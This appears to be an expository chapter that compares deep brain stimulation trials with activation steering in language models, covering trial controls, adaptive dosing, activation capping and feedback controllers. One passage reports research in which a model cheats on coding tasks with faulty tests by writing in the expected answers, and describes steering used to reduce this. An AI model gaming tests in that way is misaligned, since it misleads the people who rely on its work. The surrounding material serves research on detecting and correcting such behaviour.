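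Blinding is harder with a stimulator than with a pill, because a patient who feels tingling knows that the device is on. Researchers can check for this by asking patients to guess their group. Too many correct guesses suggest that the blinding failed, although some patients may guess correctly because the treatment is working.

A sham trial tests whether the current helps. It is weaker evidence that the site matters, because current a few millimetres away might have helped just as much. To show that the benefit comes from a particular site, researchers have to compare that site with another at a similar dose.

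### The Cologne crossover trial

In a crossover trial, each patient tries both settings in random order, so differences between patients cancel out. The order can matter too, for example if patients are more tired in the second period. Let τ be the true advantage of setting A over setting B, and π the advantage of whichever setting comes second. Patients who start with A show a difference of τ − π, and patients who start with B show τ + π. The average is

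$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(\tau-\pi)+(\tau+\pi)] = \tau.$$

This calculation can fail if the effects of the first setting carry over into the second period. Crossover trials therefore suit treatments whose effects fade quickly.

*Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation* is the protocol for a trial in Cologne that uses this design to compare two ways of choosing a contact. Thirty people with Parkinson's disease will spend one week on contacts that a team member picks from their scans and another week on contacts that experts find by testing. The rule for picking contacts from scans is similar to the one that did best in Brandt and colleagues' earlier comparison. Pulse width and frequency are the same in both weeks. Each setting starts 0.5 mA above the amplitude that relieves rigidity. Patients can adjust the amplitude for three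 days, then keep it fixed for the next three.

The patients must have had their leads for at least 10 weeks, so most of the effect of inserting them should be gone, and must have been on stable medication for at least two weeks. Only the person who handles the programming devices knows which setting is on. The other team members rate movement from videos. There is no break between the two weeks, because the effects of DBS usually fade within minutes of a change.

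The primary outcome is which week the patient preferred, a sensible choice because patients in StimFit's trial disliked settings that gave similar motor scores. The sample gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 70-to-30 split in preferences, so if neither setting clearly wins, that would be evidence only against a large difference. Neither setting is a sham, so the trial can't measure how much of the benefit comes from stimulation. But it compares contacts fairly, because each patient has the same leads and drugs in both weeks.

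In a similar trial, reported in *Initial Experience with a Crossover Study*, Mann, Noecker and colleagues (2025) asked seven patients to spend two to three weeks on settings from a computer program and the same time on standard settings. Four patients started with the standard settings and three with the program's. All seven preferred whichever they had tried first, and four withdrew after the switch to go back to it. Their preferences are therefore evidence of a strong order effect, not of a better method. Mann and colleagues suggest that patients may fear losing their improvement when their settings change, and they recommend giving each patient only one set of settings in future trials.

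The Cologne patients may be less attached to the first setting they try, because they will already be used to living with a stimulator. The team also chose a statistical test that accounts for the order in which patients try the settings. Still, if nearly everyone prefers the first week, no test could find much difference between the contacts.

### DBS for depression

Clinicians treating depression have no quick sign like wrist rigidity to tell them whether a contact works, so they depend more on trials. Their most studied target is the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain whose activity changes consistently when patients respond to antidepressants. Surgeons place the lead in the white matter (nerve fibres) there.

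The first results, from open-label studies (in which everyone knows the stimulator is on), were promising. *Deep Brain Stimulation Initiative* reports that 41 to 66% of patients had responded after six months, depending on the study. Most of these patients had already tried at least four antidepressants without success, and their current episode had lasted about five years on average, so a sudden natural recovery seemed unlikely.

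*Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer et al., 2017) describes the first sham-controlled trial of this target. Surgeons at 13 centres implanted stimulators in 90 patients. About two weeks later, a computer assigned 60 of them to active stimulation and 30 to sham for six months. Only one programmer at each centre knew who was receiving current. Patients could not change their antidepressants during this time. To reduce the effect of fluctuations, the researchers compared the average of three ratings from before surgery with the average for months 4, 5 and 6.

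A patient counted as a responder if the depression score fell by at least 40% and general functioning did not get worse. Twelve of the 60 patients with active stimulation responded (20%), as did five of the 30 with sham (17%). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$0.033 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{60} + \frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{30}} \approx 0.033 \pm 0.167,$$

or from 13 percentage points in favour of sham to 20 in favour of stimulation. The researchers had hoped for 40% against 18.5%, a gap of 21.5 points. A benefit that large is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. They had planned to include 201 patients and stopped at 90, when an interim analysis checked whether the trial was still likely to succeed.

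### Why the trial may have found no benefit

One possible explanation is the site. Experts had picked the contacts nearest to an anatomical landmark on each patient's scan, but the fibres near that landmark differ from one brain to another. By the time the trial was published, researchers had re-examined 16 earlier patients using tractography, which estimates the paths of nerve fibres from MRI scans. The active contacts reached the same bundles on both sides of the brain in every patient who had responded, but not consistently in the others. The coordinates of the contacts did not distinguish the two groups.

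The researchers found this pattern after they knew the results, so the next step was to use it in new patients. Emory University (2017) describes operations on 11 patients in which the team planned each lead's position from the patient's own fibres. After six months, eight patients (73%) had responded, and six of those were in remission. After a year, nine had improved by more than 50%.

This rate is much higher than in the sham-controlled trial, but the 95% confidence interval for eight out of 11 runs from 39 to 94%. That range includes all the response rates from the earlier open-label studies, so the new method may not have improved the response rate. The study also had no sham group, so expectation could have contributed to the result.

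Later evidence on the pathways is mixed. Mount Sinai's *Study Identifies Brain Pathways Linked to Sustained Improvement in Those Receiving Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) highlights three bundles, all of which overlap with those from the 16 patients, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the pattern. But when another group tested fibre-tract models on held-out data, none predicted the response of depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder better than chance.

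A second explanation is that six months was too short. Of the 16 patients, six had responded by six months and 12 by two years. The Scientist's *Deep Brain Stimulation Improves Depression Symptoms* describes a study that followed 28 patients for up to eight years, in which most responded and stayed better. Helen Mayberg, a co-author of the study, holds a share of a patent on the therapy. Long-term response was also high in Holtzheimer and colleagues' trial, but by then doctors could change the settings, drugs and psychotherapy, and there was no longer a sham group.

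The patients may also have been different. Those in the trial had been depressed for longer on average than those in the earlier studies. They also knew they had a one-in-three chance of getting sham stimulation, which may have lowered their expectations.

Expectation alone does not explain all the evidence, though. After the first six months, the clinicians switched on the sham group's stimulators, and these patients knew that everyone was now receiving current. They did not improve significantly over the next six months, although expectation should have helped them too if it had produced the high response rates in the open-label studies. This suggests that the trial differed from the earlier studies in some other way, such as its patients, its sites or the freedom to adjust the settings.

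A trial could separate the effect of site from that of duration by randomly assigning patients to the fibre-based target or the standard one and following both groups, still blinded, for a year or two. Every patient would receive stimulation, so nobody would spend two years on sham. A difference between the groups would be evidence that the site matters. A late improvement in both would fit an effect of duration, but without a sham group it could also be natural recovery.

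### A newer target

Researchers have since tried other parts of the brain. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 26 patients in Shanghai who were treated by stimulating the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure involved in fear and other emotions. At the last open-label follow-up, an average of 19 months in, 13 patients had responded, including nine who were in remission.

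After at least six months of open-label treatment, the patients entered a blinded crossover with two weeks of active stimulation and two weeks of sham. The clinical results of this crossover are left to a separate publication. The paper reports that theta, a slow rhythm in the nucleus, was weaker with active stimulation than with sham in the nine patients compared. So the current changed activity at the site, but this is not evidence that it relieved the depression.

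Theta also predicted who would improve. In 17 patients, its strength around the time of surgery explained 55% of the variation in improvement three months later. This would help in choosing patients if low theta identified those who benefit from stimulation, but without a sham comparison, it might equally identify those who would have recovered anyway. The 55% is also probably too high, because the researchers picked theta from many measurements in the same 17 patients.

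Even if stimulation clearly outperformed sham, that would not show that the benefit came from the bed nucleus alone, because all the patients received current through several contacts and the estimated field extended into the nucleus accumbens and the internal capsule. An earlier randomised trial of this target, with only eight patients, found no benefit. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to the trial's small size and fixed settings.

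The most recent result came in November 2026, when a team at Zhejiang University announced that five of its six patients had reached remission with a stimulator that responds to brain activity. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and that the team had not published a paper. With only six patients, the 95% confidence interval for the remission rate runs from 36% to almost 100%. *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area* points out that randomised trials of DBS for depression have yet to show a consistent benefit. The subcallosal target also looked promising before anyone compared it with sham stimulation.

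### Controls for a steering vector

An engineer can run a better crossover trial than a clinician can, because every run starts from the same state, with no effects left over from the previous one. But steering still has its own versions of the four things that can mimic a benefit.

| In a patient | In a network | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion of the lead | Disturbance from adding any vector at all | Other vectors of the same size |
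| Expectation | A judge who knows which answers come from the steered model | Judging without labels |
| Changes in medication | A new prompt or sampling method introduced along with the steering | The same prompt and sampling method in both conditions |
| Natural fluctuation | Luck in picking the best of many settings | Held-out prompts |

The commonest control is a random direction. The engineer draws a list of random numbers g and scales it to the length of the steering vector:

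$$r = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g.$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to v, so it disturbs the model by the same distance without pushing it toward the target behaviour.

One random vector is not enough as a control, because another might give a different baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction as its control when steering the share of output labelled "social" up or down. At the second-highest reported strength, the random direction lowered this share by 6.6 percentage points. Steering upward ended 23.7 points above the random direction and steering downward ended 17.8 points below it, but compared with no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24 points. Upward steering therefore appears to work better than downward steering when the baseline is the random direction, but worse when the baseline is no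 steering.

With several random vectors, the engineer can calculate how surprising the result is. If v is no better than a random vector, the chance that it beats all m of them is

$$p = \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

This is 50% for one random vector and 5% for 19.

Random directions are also an easy test to pass, because a trained network may hardly react to most of them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore added two harder controls. One is a vector from the same examples with shuffled labels. In the politeness example, the two differences were (2, −1) and (2, 3). Swapping "polite" and "rude" in the second pair reverses its sign, and the average becomes

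$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(2,-1)-(2,3)] = (0,-2).$$

The part that the pairs had in common has cancelled out. What remains comes from the same prompts but no longer represents politeness.

Raj's other control uses directions that change the model's unrelated predictions as much as the steering vector does, measured by KL divergence, instead of directions of the same length. If the steering vector beats this control, it is doing more than disturbing the model. Across four models and seven behaviours, the steering vectors did substantially better than all three kinds of control.

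All of these controls test the direction. To test the layer, the engineer has to steer at other layers, building a vector for each one and trying it over its own range of doses. If ten layers work equally well, the chosen layer has no advantage over the others, even if the vector is specific to the behaviour.

The judge, whether a person or another model, should also be blinded, seeing the answers in random order without knowing which came from the steered model. Steering can leave traces such as repeated phrases, much as tingling can reveal that a stimulator is on. To check the blinding, the engineer can ask the judge to guess which answer in each pair came from the steered model. If the guesses are mostly right, the judge may be reacting to style, and a grading rule that leaves less room for judgment would be safer.

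### Why the prompts must be new

Picking the best result from many tests can show a benefit where none exists. Suppose that a model gives up 42% of its correct answers and that steering has no effect at any of its 28 layers. The engineer tests each layer on a different set of 100 questions. Each result has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, and the best of the 28 will be about two standard errors better than the average, so one layer will seem to have cut the rate to about 32%. On new questions, the rate at that layer will probably return to about 42%.

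Raj guarded against this by choosing each layer and coefficient on one set of questions and testing them on another, with no second attempt if the test went badly. An engineer loses this protection by picking a layer after seeing the final results, as happened in the study of resistance to steering.

The gains in behaviour carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the gains on the first set and those on the new questions. The settings were less reliable at preserving general ability. Raj allowed scores on three tests of general ability to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and counted a setting as successful only if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings succeeded with the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% with the 3-point limit and 76.8% with the 5-point limit.

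Part of the failure at 1 point may be a matter of sample size. Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit, and the largest tests had 1,500 questions. If steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of them, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{1500}} \approx 0.010,$$

or one percentage point. A setting that does no harm on average would then fail each test about half of the time. An engineer would need considerably larger tests to confirm the 1-point limits in the indication for sycophancy.

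### Vectors far larger than the natural change

Even if a vector passes all these tests, it may not put the model into the state that the model itself uses for the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether steering does this.

They began with a case where an edit really changes such a state. For example, suppose a model has written down 3 and must now double it. If an engineer changes the model's internal record from 3 to 5, but not the text, the model should answer 10. If the next step is to add 1 instead of doubling, it should answer 6. An edit that only made "10" a more likely answer would fail this second test.

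Shih and colleagues trained models on a puzzle in which each move updates a hidden value, then changed that value inside the model. In two versions of the puzzle, the next step followed the changed value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits elsewhere in the activation. When they swapped the next move for another, the result changed to match.

They then tried function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average output of selected attention heads. On the first version of the puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next step in 64.3% of new examples. But its direction was quite different from that of the successful edit (cosine 0.25), and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the hidden value. Two interventions can therefore have similar effects on behaviour while making different changes inside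 the model.

The next experiment used more ordinary tasks. A Qwen model had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The "correct" prompts gave the right answer for each word, while the "shuffled" prompts mixed up the answers, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", the Spanish for "cat". On the shuffled prompts, the researchers added a function vector to restore the right answer.

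For comparison, they took the activations at the last token of the correct prompt and copied them into the shuffled run, at the chosen layer and every later one. This gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They set its effect to 1 and measured everything else as a fraction of it:

$$E = \frac{\text{average gain of the right answer over the alternative}}{\text{average gain from copying at all these layers}}.$$

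| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, copied at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three other structured directions, same full size | 0.612 to 0.665 | 0.085 or less |
| Random direction, same full size | 0.175 | 0.085 or less |

The "natural size" is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vector's length was 210.80 in Qwen, or 77 times the median, and 20.22 in Llama, or 26 times the median. The vectors had almost no effect when scaled to the natural size, and neither did the model's own activation from the correct prompt when copied in at that layer alone. The full-length vectors therefore worked without recreating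 the state that the model normally reaches there.

In Llama, none of the same-size controls worked, so the effect was specific to the vector for the right task. In Qwen, three of the controls did at least as well as the function vector. Two of them were differences between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success is less surprising. The third was a function vector for another task. An engineer who had compared Qwen's vector only with the random direction would have seen 0.544 against 0.175 and concluded that the vector was specific to the past tense.

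Shih and colleagues also added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. Subtracting the vector soon after it was added removed the task-specific effect, so the model had apparently not turned it into a lasting state of its own. These results cover one layer and one task for each model, selected because steering worked well there. They are good evidence that successful steering can be unnatural in this sense, but they can't show how often it is.

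Engineers can quickly make a rough version of this check from the steering coefficient, α. If they have not rescaled a mean-difference vector, α = 1 moves the activation by the average difference between the two sets of examples, so α = 20 moves it by about 20 times that difference. A coefficient that large is a reason to doubt any claim that the model now "believes" or "intends" what the vector stands for, though not a reason to reject the setting.

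### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Copying activations can also mislead researchers, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes. Researchers often copy only one direction of an activation from one run to another and leave the rest unchanged. If the output changes, they may wrongly conclude that the model stores the feature they are studying in that direction.

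A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 for prompts about Paris and 0 for prompts about Rome, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every normal prompt, though later layers would react strongly if it changed. Neither coordinate carries the city to the output. Now take the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 and copy it from a Paris prompt, a = (2, 0), to a Rome prompt, b = (0, 0):

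$$b' = b + \big(u\cdot a - u\cdot b\big)\,u = (0,0) + \sqrt{2}\,u = (1,\ 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The diagonal combines a coordinate that varies but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but otherwise never varies, so it only seems to store the city. The same illusion can occur when researchers copy several directions at once.

One can check for this by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). The Paris and Rome prompts have the same value along that direction, so copying it does nothing. If the effect remains after the removal, this particular explanation is wrong.

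In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected to the word "illusion". They argued that some reasonable explanations would count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how the directions had been trained and tested. Both sides agree that copying the direction changes the output, but they disagree about what the direction represents. For steering, the risk is probably greatest with vectors that engineers train for their effect. A vector computed instead as the mean difference between the Paris and Rome prompts would be (2, 0), which has no effect in this example.

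### What an engineer can claim

How much evidence an engineer needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Steering changes the behaviour | Blind comparison of the steered and unsteered model on new prompts, with the setting fixed in advance |
| This direction matters | A larger effect than many random vectors, shuffled-label vectors and vectors for unrelated tasks, at equal size and equal disturbance |
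| This layer matters | A larger effect than at other layers, each at its own best dose |
| Steering sets the state that the model itself uses | An effect at the natural size, and later steps that use the changed value correctly even when those steps change |

A developer who only wants a less sycophantic model can stop at the first row, provided the model also passes the tests for preserved behaviours. Doctors likewise use many treatments without understanding how they work. But if an unrelated vector of the same size reduces sycophancy just as much, the developer shouldn't call the original a "sycophancy vector" or use its layer to predict where the next model represents sycophancy.

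## Letting the dose follow a measured signal

The methods described so far keep the dose fixed once someone has chosen it, but the right dose can change. A person with Parkinson's disease often moves well for a few hours after taking levodopa and badly once it wears off, so an amplitude that suits the bad hours may cause dyskinesias in the good ones. Adaptive DBS measures a brain rhythm and adjusts the amplitude automatically. Some steering methods similarly adjust the coefficient using a measurement of the model's activations. Both approaches will set the wrong dose if the measurement is wrong.

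### The dual-threshold rule

The usual signal is beta power, the strength of the rhythm that accompanies slowness and stiffness. Both levodopa and stimulation lower it. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of using it in a Medtronic stimulator.

The single-threshold mode moves the amplitude to an upper limit when beta power rises above a threshold, and to a lower limit when it falls below. Each move takes 250 milliseconds, so the device can respond to individual bursts of beta. The dual-threshold mode works over minutes, to follow the effects of medication. If $A_t$ is the current amplitude, $\beta_t$ the latest reading of beta power, and L and U the lower and upper thresholds, the rule is

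$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(A_t + u,\ A_{\max}) & \text{if } \beta_t > U,\\ A_t & \text{if } L \le \beta_t \le U,\\ \max(A_t - d,\ A_{\min}) & \text{if } \beta_t < L, \end{cases}$$

where u and d are the sizes of a step up and a step down.

The table applies the rule to six readings, starting from 2.5 mA. The limits, 2.2 and 2.9 mA, come from a patient followed for eight weeks in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The other numbers are invented: thresholds of 700 and 1,000 in the device's units, and steps of 0.2 mA up and 0.1 mA down.

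| Reading | Beta power | Action | New amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | Raise | 2.7 mA |
| 2 | 1,080 | Raise | 2.9 mA |
| 3 | 1,200 | Raise, but already at the limit | 2.9 mA |
| 4 | 850 | Hold | 2.9 mA |
| 5 | 600 | Lower | 2.8 mA |
| 6 | 550 | Lower | 2.7 mA |

In the trial that Stanslaski and colleagues describe, clinicians set the upper limit at the highest safe amplitude that controlled symptoms when the patient was off medication, and the lower limit at the lowest amplitude that still worked when the patient was on it. Some earlier systems could turn the current down to zero, and in at least one study this occasionally let symptoms return.

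To set the thresholds, the clinicians then took the patient off medication, held the amplitude at each limit for 30 seconds, and averaged the beta power. The average at the lower limit became the upper threshold, and the average at the upper limit became the lower threshold. These measurements also show whether raising the amplitude lowers beta power, as the rule requires.

### ADAPT-PD and the Berlin patients

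That trial, ADAPT-PD, is the largest test of adaptive DBS at home, and its results appear in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. They kept diaries of their good hours, when their symptoms were well controlled without troublesome dyskinesias. The goal was for at least half of the participants to have about as many good hours on adaptive stimulation as on continuous stimulation.

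In the dual-threshold mode, 91% of participants met this standard, as did 79% in the single-threshold mode. But the researchers set the standard after the fact, and participants could lose up to two hours of good time a day and still meet it. The comparison with continuous stimulation was also open-label. Participants did not know which adaptive mode they had, but they knew they had moved to a new kind of treatment, and they filled in the diaries themselves.

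Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) add in their review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, that about a third of the 68 patients were left out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their signal was too poor. Good time rose by about 1.4 hours a day on average, but results varied widely between patients. In the dual-threshold mode, 22 did better than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse. In the single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse.

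Adaptive stimulation might at least save energy. The trial paper reports a saving only in the single-threshold mode, of 15%. Koeglsperger and colleagues give 13% for that mode and 11% for the other. They also note that recording brain activity can raise a device's power demand by up to about 15%, so the battery may last no longer.

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller series of eight patients in Berlin. Programming adaptive stimulation took an average of 7.8 visits per patient, and as many as 13. Patients rated their well-being at home several times a day, and the average rating rose from 5.9 points on continuous stimulation to 6.7 on adaptive. Six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The patients knew which kind they were getting, so expectation may explain some of the improvement.

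At the first follow-up visit, the amplitude had stuck at one of its limits in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres. In one of them, beta power rarely fell below the lower threshold, so the device kept the amplitude at its upper limit for most of the day. The clinicians fixed this by raising the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. In another patient, thresholds based on recordings in the clinic were too high for daily life, so the amplitude stayed at its lower limit while symptoms persisted. Busch and colleagues therefore recommend setting thresholds from several days of recordings at home.

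### When movement raises the reading

Movement can produce electrical artefacts that the device counts as beta power. When a patient with dyskinesia moves a lot, the reading rises and the device delivers more current. The extra current can make the dyskinesia worse, which can produce more artefacts. With the settings in the table above, the current would rise from 2.5 to 2.9 mA after two such readings and stay there for as long as the artefact lasted.

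Four of the eight Berlin patients had periods of dyskinesia even though the amplitude was following beta power as intended. That does not prove that artefacts caused them all. But in one patient, a test in the clinic confirmed that the rise in beta power during walking was mainly an artefact. The team made three changes for this patient:

- They used only the signal from the less affected side of the brain to control both sides.
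- They lowered the upper limit.
- They made the device wait until the signal had been high for 3.6 seconds before reacting.

The delay filters out brief artefacts but not longer errors, such as those caused by a ten-minute walk. The upper limit protects the patient during these longer errors.

Each limit therefore has to be acceptable even if the stimulator reaches it in the wrong medication state, so it matters which state clinicians test it in. In ADAPT-PD they first chose the upper limit off medication, when the patient needs the most current. But an artefact could push the dose up while the patient is on medication and already prone to dyskinesia. Busch and colleagues advise testing the upper limit on medication too when this is possible. Tests on medication had set the lower limit too low in four of the eight patients, so for such cases Busch and colleagues recommend finding the lowest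 effective amplitude off medication.

The limits were also close together. Among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation and kept the same contact, the upper limit averaged 0.23 mA above their old fixed amplitude and the lower limit 0.33 mA below it. Adaptive control made small adjustments around a dose that had already worked for a long time.

Participants in ADAPT-PD could also pause adaptive stimulation at any time and return to their old settings. In one patient, Cui and colleagues used adaptive stimulation on the left side, where the beta signal was strong, and kept a fixed dose on the right, where it was weak.

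### Scaling the dose to the input

An adaptive dose can help in a network because inputs need different amounts of steering. If one prompt needs a coefficient of at least 2 and produces nonsense above 5, while another needs at least 7 and produces nonsense above 10, no constant coefficient works for both. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model of steering in diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over several passes.

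The gates described earlier switch steering on for some inputs and off for others. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, makes the gate continuous. At each layer, a probe estimates the probability g(h) that an activation comes from undesired text, such as toxic language, and the software mixes the steered and unsteered activations in that proportion. When the steering consists of adding αv, this gives

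$$h' = (1-g(h))\,h + g(h)\,(h+\alpha v) = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,v.$$

An activation with g = 0.9 gets almost the full dose and one with g = 0.1 gets very little. Since g cannot exceed 1, the dose at any layer cannot exceed α.

The researchers trained the probes on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. To compare the method with a constant dose, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering general knowledge by no more than 3%. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' answers, in per cent, for a mean-difference vector.

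| Model | Unsteered | Constant dose | Scaled dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

This comparison of doses is fair because both methods were allowed the same amount of damage. In these tests by the method's developers, the scaled dose removed roughly a quarter to a third of the toxicity that constant steering left.

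### Activation capping

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), also sets the dose separately for each activation. Its formula, given earlier, adds just enough of the assistant direction to raise the projection to a floor τ. If τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 4 gets a push of 1, and one with a projection of 6 gets none.

Lu and colleagues chose the floor from 912,000 recorded answers in which models played themselves or other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The 25th percentile was also close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

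Their signal only partly predicted harmful behavior. In one experiment, they asked Qwen to play a character and then made a harmful request. The projection during the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more likely to do harm. The projection therefore measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, and capping it will also correct some harmless characters.

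Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used capping against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing in the expected answers. Here the cap is a ceiling, which removes whatever part of the projection exceeds τ:

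$$h' = h - \max(0,\ v\cdot h - \tau)\,v.$$

They report that this significantly reduced cheating at little cost to the model's abilities, and changed its activations less than constant steering did.

They also took care over what the signal measured. A direction for "about to cheat" overlapped with one for "about to refuse to cheat" (cosine 0.35), probably because both occur when the model is about to finish a turn. A probe for cheating alone could therefore react to any model that is nearly finished. To avoid this, they scaled both directions to length one, giving a and b, and steered along a − b. What the two share lies along a + b, and

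$$(a-b)\cdot(a+b) = a\cdot a - b\cdot b = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

so the shared part no longer affects the reading.

Waiting for a signal to persist, as the Berlin team did with DBS, may not work as well here. The projection became especially volatile shortly before the model cheated, and Meek and colleagues suspect that short spikes predict cheating better than a sustained rise does. Waiting would filter out noise, but it could also filter out those spikes.

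### Feedback in language and robot models

In full feedback control, the software measures the result of its last dose and uses the remaining error to set the next one. The most common design is the PID controller, which adds three terms:

$$\alpha_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I \sum_{s\le t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

Here $e_t$ is the error, the gap between the target and the measurement, and each of the three constants sets the weight of one term. The first term depends on the present error, the second on the total of past errors, and the third on how fast the error is changing.

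The second term matters because a correction proportional to the error can leave some of the error in place. If the controller removes half of the error at each layer of a network and the layer then adds 1, the error settles at 2, the solution of $e = 0.5e + 1$. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, argue that ordinary steering has this weakness. In their experiments, adding the sum of past errors removed the lasting error but overshot the target, and the third term reduced the overshoot. However, they calculate the errors from average activations over a training set, so the controller shapes the steering vectors in advance and does not react to each new prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a controller that does react, by measuring the error at each layer while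 the model runs.

The clearest comparison with constant steering comes from robotics. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. They tried to make a simulated arm move higher or faster while it did household tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave. They used two controllers, a PID and one based on reinforcement learning, which was rewarded for both the steered movement and finishing the task. The table gives averages over four sets of tasks.

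| Coefficient | Tasks completed, height steering | Tasks completed, speed steering | Average speed, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 71.4% | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant, 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Constant, 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Constant, 20 | 27.4% | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

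The controllers hardly changed the arm's average speed (last column), although the PID's target was 30 cm/s. Feedback looks much better than a constant coefficient of 20, but a constant coefficient of 5 did about as well as the PID on both measures. The higher completion rate with reinforcement learning may come from training a separate controller on each task, with a reward for completing it, rather than from better steering.

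A second set of simulated tasks gives better evidence. The unsteered arm averaged 16.9 cm/s and completed 40% of these tasks. The PID controller raised the speed to 18.9 cm/s and completion to 45.8%, and reinforcement learning raised them to 21.4 cm/s and 48.9%. A constant coefficient of 20 raised the speed to 25.2 cm/s but cut completion to 14.9%. Babu and colleagues did not report results for a smaller constant on these tasks, so it is still unknown how much either method improves on a well-chosen constant.

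These controllers also had an unusually good sensor, since the simulator gives the arm's exact height and speed. An engineer who wants to reduce sycophancy or deception has no such exact measurement and has to rely on a probe.

### How a probe can raise the dose by mistake

A probe can rank examples correctly and still lead to the wrong dose. Suppose that in testing, harmless texts score −2, −1 and 0 and harmful ones score 2, 3 and 4, so the engineer starts steering at 1. In the finished product, prompts are longer and every score is 4 points higher. The harmful texts still score highest, so the AUROC is still a perfect 1.0, but the harmless texts now score 2, 3 and 4, and the software steers them all. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. The Berlin patient whose thresholds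 worked only in the clinic had much the same problem.

With activation capping, a bad reading can produce a very large dose, because the method limits the projection but not the size of the push. If the floor is 5 and an activation's projection is −10, the push is 15, whether the model has left its usual character or the prompt is just strange.

The dose can run away only if steering also raises the reading that controls it. This could happen because a model's output becomes part of its input as it writes. For example, a probe for dangerous requests might control how strongly the software steers the model toward refusal. If the steering makes the model explain at length why a request is dangerous, those words could raise the probe's reading, and the software would steer harder.

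Let $r_0$ be the reading without steering, k the change in the reading per unit of dose, and G the dose per unit of reading. The reading is then $r_0 + k\alpha$ and the next dose is G times that. If the dose settles, it settles at

$$\alpha = \frac{G\,r_0}{1 - Gk}.$$

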